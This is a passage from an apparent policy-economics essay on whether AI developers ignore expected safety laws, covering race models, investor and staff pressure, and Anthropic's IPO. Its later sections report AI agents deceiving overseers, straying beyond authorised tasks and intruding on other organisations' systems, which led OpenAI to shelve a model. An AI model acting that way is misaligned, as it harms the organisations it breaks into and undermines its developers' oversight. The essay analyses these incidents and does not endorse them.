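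- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail if it does, so it loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster in this and other cases, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

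| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safer with fewer teams, with less enmity, and when capability matters more than risk-taking. (There is an exception: extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own.)

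More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know least. If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because more caution would tempt the second team to take greater risks to overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. Their two firms can change speed at any time, whereas the teams in the older model choose once. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, so the rival gains little from speeding up. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a rival can build a larger lead before the other firm reacts. Real developers choose their speed repeatedly and keep unreleased models secret, so this newer model is probably the better guide.

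However, openness may lead a rival to invest sooner. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress. If the developer's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt both firms, its warnings still reduce the expected risk. They may not if someone else rewards the developer for issuing them.

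*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move and an unsafe one that was faster and paid more. Unsafe moves raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and, less consistently, when they were behind.

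The setback resembles a penalty that the winner can't escape, so even an inescapable penalty may restrain racers less than lawmakers hope. But the participants were not running companies, and the findings about opponents and race position come from analyses that the researchers had not planned.

### Whether safety work costs a lead

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes that rules slow firms down, citing among other evidence a pilot of NIST's risk-management framework in which 67 per cent of participants said it streamlined their work. This is plausible for ordinary management, but we can infer little from it about a developer that postpones training a model for six weeks.

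The premise is therefore true of only some precautions. In the trillion-dollar example, an expected penalty of $1.5 billion justifies any step that lowers the developer's chance of winning by less than 0.15 percentage points. The developer might keep better records and run quick tests because it expects a law, yet ignore the same law when deciding whether to delay a model.

### Whether a lead would last

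Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

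Rivals can also copy a model by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported more than 16 million exchanges made for this purpose through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries and companies have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on capital and manufacturing skill. They accept that AI that improves itself might also produce a lasting lead, but they doubt it, because they expect hardware and electricity to limit its growth and rivals to catch up once they have such systems too.

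However, a lead may not need to last long. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. The lead might also be harder to copy. Rivals learned from o1 because OpenAI released it, but a developer that used its best model only for its own research would reveal much less.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a lead in superintelligent AI would be decisive for a state only if the AI increased military power very suddenly and undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the gains were gradual, other states would keep up or intervene. A developer that expects gradual gains therefore has little reason to count on a decisive advantage.

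Leaks can also change how hard developers race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. The labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. Real releases come later and are incomplete, so they would weaken the race less.

### Whether governments could stop the leader

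Rival states might try to stop a developer before it gains a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they would sabotage any country's bid for a "strategic monopoly" with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A developer's own government could intervene more easily by suspending a model, cutting off the supply of chips or taking over the company, and a developer can't hide or quickly move its data centres.

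But a government has to act before the advantage becomes decisive. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligent AI would also gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed. Officials may be reluctant to stop a company that keeps their country ahead of China. They also need legal authority to intervene. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

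A developer that expected the government to take its trillion-dollar gain would have less reason to race for it, but perhaps not much less. If it saw a 50 per cent chance of losing the whole gain to the government, the safety step would cost it $15 billion instead of $30 billion, which is still ten times the expected penalty. The US Constitution also entitles owners to compensation when the government takes their property, so the developer's owners would probably keep some of the gain.

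The premise that a winner could escape the rules is therefore the least certain of the four. It holds only if the firm gains its advantage suddenly and the government notices too late or chooses not to act. The claim that an ordinary fine is too small does not depend on either condition.

### Whether an unsafe win is worth having

The owners of a company gain nothing by winning if their AI then destroys the company or kills them. Suppose the safety step lowers the developer's chance of winning from 30 to 27 per cent but raises the chance that a win is safe from 80 to 90 per cent. The developer's chance of a safe win would rise from 24 per cent (30 × 0.8) to 24.3 per cent (27 × 0.9), so it would take the step even if no law existed.

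Self-interest protects the public much less when the developer already thinks the risk is fairly low. Suppose the step raised the chance that a win would be safe from 97 to 99 per cent. The expected prize would fall from $291 billion to $267 billion, so the developer would skip the step. If an unsafe win would cost the public $10 trillion, the step would prevent an expected $63 billion of harm, but the developer ignores this because it can lose no more than the prize. In this example, a developer that is already at least 90 per cent confident that a win would be safe wouldn't take the step even if it removed all the remaining risk.

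Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern. In their model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible at intermediate levels. They assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

People can fear a rival's success more than they fear a disaster of their own making. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligent AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, they build the AI. A developer that thought its rivals careless could reason the same way.

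Gan tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. The prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference between the chance of catastrophe in a race and under a common rule in the main scenario, and 44 per cent in a less dangerous one. But Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then calculated how strongly the prize would have to attract them to race that fast, so these percentages don't show how strongly real developers want to win.

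### What the leaders of AI companies say

Company leaders talk openly about how much AI could earn. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and is "such a glittering prize" that restraining it is very difficult. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was promoting a total market of $30 trillion before its stock-market listing. A company seeking investors has reason to choose a large number, but leaders who use such figures are unlikely to think the prize is small.

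AI companies also talk about a race between countries. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, in its submission, called AI development a "global competition". Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI. The OpenAI and Google submissions were advice on government policy. Companies can find talk of a race useful whether or not they believe it, and Abiri argues that they use it to resist regulation.

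No leader claims in these statements that one company could put itself beyond the law, but this proves little, because a leader who believed it would have good reason not to say so. Still, Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart doesn't suggest that he considers Anthropic's lead secure. In a statement on American AI leadership, he also said there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". Those words alone are weak evidence, but Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November did put part of its lead at risk.

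These leaders probably think that the prize is enormous and that some safety work slows them down. Those beliefs are enough to make an ordinary fine look small. There is much less evidence that they expect to escape the law altogether.

### Why such a firm may want rules for everyone

If a law made every developer take the safety step and slowed them all equally, the developer in the example would still have a 30 per cent chance of winning. The chance that its win would be safe would rise from 97 to 99 per cent, increasing its expected prize from $291 billion to $297 billion. Taking the step alone would cut the expected prize to $267 billion. The developer can therefore reasonably refuse to take the step alone and still campaign for a law that requires it.

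Amodei has argued something close to this. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that competition would make it harder to work on the risks of autonomous AI and that "the only solution is legislation". In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Elon Musk backed his call for coordinated pacing (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

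Gan's model suggests that a common rule could achieve far more than one lab's restraint. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting how much computing power each lab uses to improve its models would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no speed limit, would cut that chance only to 54 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed dangers, but they illustrate why Gan expects the September White House pact, which sets no limit on speed, to do little to slow development.

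The kind of rule needed depends on how dangerous developers think the race is. If each would rather race even if its rivals held back, as in the earlier example of five developers free-riding on each other's restraint, only enforcement can stop them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In that case, inspections that prove everyone has stopped might be enough, because nobody would want to cheat.

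A company may also want binding rules because they protect its position. Karpf points out that the company calling for a slowdown was winning. When Amodei proposed in June that the government require testing and block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A rule that slows everyone equally helps whoever is ahead. That advantage doesn't easily explain why rivals supported the idea too, although they give up little by supporting it publicly. A company's support would be more convincing if it backed a rule that let competitors catch up.

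A developer that sincerely supports a law won't necessarily act as if the law already applied. Taking the safety step before its rivals have to would still cost the developer in the example $24 billion.

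## Whether investors and staff bring expected rules into the present

A developer that expects to win a fast race may dismiss a fine due in three years, but a fall in its share price or the loss of senior researchers hurts it now. Investors and staff can react to an expected rule years before any official enforces it, so their pressure doesn't depend on courts or agencies surviving a takeoff. This pressure makes a developer more careful only if taking care reduces these losses.

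Suppose investors see a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cost a careless developer $20 billion and a careful one $5 billion. That prospect should lower their valuation of the careless developer by $10 billion and of the careful one by only $2.5 billion. A safety programme that made the careless developer careful would therefore add $7.5 billion to its value today, or $4.5 billion after subtracting a programme cost of $3 billion, even if its leaders think the law will never apply to it.

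The reward for being careful disappears if the law would cost every developer the same, because the share price then falls whatever the developer does. It also disappears if investors can't tell which developers are careful. Independent audits could help, since investors can act on a published audit even when no agency can punish a bad result.

Share prices matter most to a company that needs to raise money. A developer raising $50 billion must sell 5 per cent of its equity at a valuation of $1 trillion, but 6.25 per cent at $800 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will depend on investors for years.

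### The market fall after the midterms

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that Democrats in Congress and the states would crack down on AI. That could mean strict safety laws or limits on building data centres, and the two would hurt different companies. The figures below come from The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

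| Type of company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia 9%, Advanced Micro Devices 17% |
| Companies that rent out AI computing power | CoreWeave 10%, Nebius 15% |
| Data-centre operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN more than 14% each |
| Large technology companies | Alphabet 2.2%, Amazon 2.2%, Microsoft 3.6% |

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so a strict law on frontier models would apply to it directly. Alphabet's shares fell less than half as much as the index, while those of companies that supply and run data centres fell most. Investors therefore seem to have worried more about construction than about safety rules. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the new data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising,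 and chip makers would also lose sales if a safety law slowed the training of new models.

Economists usually try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They use past data to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a is the company's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.5, the market falls 2 per cent and the company falls 9 per cent. The model predicts a fall of 3 per cent, so the abnormal return is −6 per cent. For a company worth $500 billion, that is a loss of $30 billion.

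The estimated abnormal return depends heavily on which market researchers use for comparison. If they used the Nasdaq, which fell 5.5 per cent, the model would predict a fall of 8.25 per cent and the abnormal return would shrink to less than 1 per cent. They would instead need to compare AI companies with companies that AI rules would hardly affect.

They would also have to allow for what investors already expected. If investors had thought a Democratic victory 70 per cent likely, share prices would already have reflected most of its effect. The remaining 6 per cent fall would be only 30 per cent of the full effect, which would therefore be 20 per cent. Norman and Schlenker used prediction-market odds to deal with this problem in their study of the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

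Even a well-designed event study would struggle to separate safety rules from everything else that happened that week:

- Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).
- Shares in general rose on 4 November, when investors already knew about the Democratic victory. NPR attributes the rise to relief that the result was clear. AI shares fell that day, however, so a study of 5 November alone would miss part of the reaction.
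- Tesla and SpaceX fell particularly sharply. Elon Musk, who controls both, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republicans, and investors feared that Democrats would scrutinise his companies.
- Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-centre projects run by Nebius and IREN, two of the companies that fell most.
- Investors already doubted that AI spending would pay off. The Nasdaq had been falling since its record on 6 October.

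News that concerns only safety rules would make a better test. Researchers could look at a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, or a court ruling on California's SB 53, and compare frontier developers with data-centre companies. If the developers fell in value and the data-centre companies did not, the expected rule would be the likely cause.

Lenders may push developers to act on expected rules more reliably than shareholders do. A shareholder can gain enormously if a developer wins the race, whereas a lender gets back only the loan and interest, so it focuses more on what could go wrong. On 5 November the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to a record of about 12.7 per cent a year. A company that has to borrow at such rates builds less, whatever it believes about a takeoff. But high rates give it a reason to be more careful only if lenders charge safer companies less.

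### Anthropic's share offering

Five days after the fall, Anthropic set a price range for its first public sale of shares that valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion that some news outlets had reported weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Fear of regulation may explain part of the difference. But the company's revenue growth had also slowed, and Nvidia, one of its main partners, had just opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive.

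Anthropic then priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had asked, and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 per cent on the first day of trading, 19 November, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors may have expected any new law to be mild, or to hurt Anthropic's rivals more. They may also have thought that the profits from AI would far exceed the cost of any law.

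The size of the company makes these explanations hard to tell apart. In an earlier example, a $10 billion penalty with an even chance of arriving in three years was equivalent to losing $3.7 billion today for someone who expected no takeoff, or about 0.2 per cent of the company's $1.75 trillion value. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. A change of 0.2 per cent would not be noticeable among swings that large, so investors would not visibly reward a manager for avoiding the penalty.

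Investors who expect a takeoff would discount the penalty much as the developer does. With a takeoff rate of 1 a year and no enforcement afterwards, the same penalty was worth only $0.18 billion. If the share price gave equal weight to investors who expect a takeoff and those who don't, skipping a precaution would cost the developer about $1.9 billion in market value, ten times its own estimate. Equal weighting probably gives the doubters too much influence, because people who doubt that AI will progress quickly are unlikely to pay a trillion-dollar price for a company whose plan depends on it.

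### What the filing tells investors about regulation

Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page IPO filing to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its main concern about regulation is partly that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions.

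A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to say less about safety rather than to take more care. Anthropic says it will continue its political advocacy anyway. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it also warns that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated regions.

Risk warnings are weak evidence of what a company expects, since lawyers include them to protect it from lawsuits. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn about policy changes. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the need to attract investors led the company to present itself as less cautious.

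*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. Share prices also reflect little of those risks, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth.

Anthropic's investors also have little direct control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders have 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors can sell their shares if they consider the company reckless, but they cannot order it to stop. The same arrangement also limits their power to cut safety spending.

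### What directors and staff have to lose

A founder with a large stake might accept a small chance of ruin for a good chance of a trillion-dollar payoff. An outside director who earns a modest fee would gain far less and still has a career to protect. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can also sue the company's directors personally if the filing was materially misleading. Directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. Buyers must sue no later than three years after the offering, so a director who takes the possibility of an AI takeoff seriously may still expect any lawsuit to come before it.

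Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee a company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI safety law would give directors more to oversee, and many would probably want a monitoring system in place before the law took effect. However, insurers often pay these claims, as they did in the $237.5 million settlement of a similar case against Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes.

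Staff who own shares can have financial reasons both to release a model quickly and to delay it for more tests. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of shares that she can sell in six months. Delaying a model for more tests would lower the share price by 3 per cent, costing her $120,000. Releasing it without the tests would add a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that cuts the price by 40 per cent, an expected loss of $80,000. If she cares only about money, she prefers to release. Now suppose a strict bill is pending and investors expect a scandal to help it pass, so a scandal would cut the price by 70 per cent. Her expected loss from releasing rises to $140,000, and she prefers the delay. The bill changes her financial interest during those six months, even if Congress never passes it.

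Safety researchers often care less about the share price. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Prepare for split political responses to AI* (UTV.ie, 2026), relaying a report by the radio station WHYY, adds that Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger agreed with him about how seriously some insiders take the danger. They seem to have spoken out of conviction, not because they expected a law.

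Expected rules can still give staff who warn about dangers more influence. A researcher's warning threatens a developer more when legislators are looking for reasons to act. SB 53 already protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, so some of them can go to the authorities without waiting for a new law.

Investors and safety researchers who expect a fast takeoff may both ignore a future fine. But the investors may buy more shares, while the researchers have more reason to object to an unsafe model now.

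### Safety work that outlasts the expectation

A developer that has prepared for an expected law may stay prepared even if the law becomes less likely, because keeping a safety team costs less than creating one. Suppose a safety team costs $60 million to set up and $10 million a year to run, and a developer without one loses $50 million a year if the law applies. Over five years, ignoring interest, creating the team saves money on average only if the chance that the law applies throughout is above 44%. Once the team exists, keeping it saves money on average as long as that chance is above 20%.

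| Chance of the law | A developer without a team | A developer with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Above 44% | Sets one up | Keeps it |
| 20% to 44% | Does not set one up | Keeps it |
| Below 20% | Does not set one up | Closes it |

A developer that set up its team when the law seemed 60 per cent likely would therefore keep it if the chance fell to 30 per cent. Economists call this lasting effect hysteresis. It partly offsets the harm from vetoes and delays, though only for firms that prepared before the reversal.

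Closing a team may also hurt a developer, because members may resign and say why, and a victim's lawyers could use the closure as evidence that the developer knew about a risk and stopped looking for it. Still, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, less than a year after announcing it. A better test of whether safety work outlasts the rules that prompted it would be to find out which developers kept the testing they had set up to meet the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order after President Trump revoked it.

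### Why OpenAI shelved a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

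Expected federal regulation was probably not the main reason. Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that month that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. California already required OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a flagship model's revenue.

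Reputation and liability are stronger explanations. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. OpenAI already faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach. If it had released a model that failed tests for this kind of behaviour, and the model had then broken into another company's systems, the victims could have used the test results to help show that OpenAI knew of the danger. Business customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

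There is also some evidence of conviction. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July while it investigated what its agents had done. A company worried only about bad publicity from a release could have kept training, but OpenAI may have paused to find a fault that would have made later models harder to sell.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after the midterms had made a strict law more likely. If fear of a law had been the main obstacle in September, the midterms might have made OpenAI more hesitant. The release is only weak evidence against that explanation, because OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, so the company had less reason to hold it back.

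### The debate over keeping models internal

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also debated whether to use future frontier models only inside their companies. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

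Anthropic's point bears on whether withholding a model from the public counts as restraint. A developer that does so can still use the model to build the next one, and it reveals less to its rivals. It might withhold the model because it fears it, or because it wants a decisive advantage. A law that covered only released models would make withholding them more attractive. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

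Investors would probably push for release. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. Its commitments for computing power equal nearly ten years of revenue at that rate, and it can't easily pay for them with models it doesn't release. That pressure makes it harder to keep a dangerous model internal, but also harder to race in secret.

How a developer treats a model that it has not released could help to show what is holding it back.

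| Main cause | Likely treatment of the model | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regulation | Withholds only the uses that the rule would cover | Releases speed up after a bill fails |
| Reputation | Withholds uses that customers or the press would notice | Caution rises after a publicised accident, even with no bill pending |
| Liability | Restricts any use that could injure outsiders, including internal use | Policy changes after a court ruling or on lawyers' advice |
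| Conviction | Restricts internal use too, and may stop training | Caution continues when nobody outside would know |

Of the possible motives, conviction fits the staff debate best, because many employees seem worried about the models themselves and some want to stop training altogether. Their companies may not share that conviction. Minutes of release decisions would be the most useful evidence of the companies' motives, especially if they recorded which arguments persuaded executives who had first wanted to go ahead. Researchers could also check when OpenAI adopted the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If OpenAI adopted it just after the Hugging Face breach, reputation or liability would be the likelier cause. If it did so just after the Senate negotiations became public, that would point to expected regulation.
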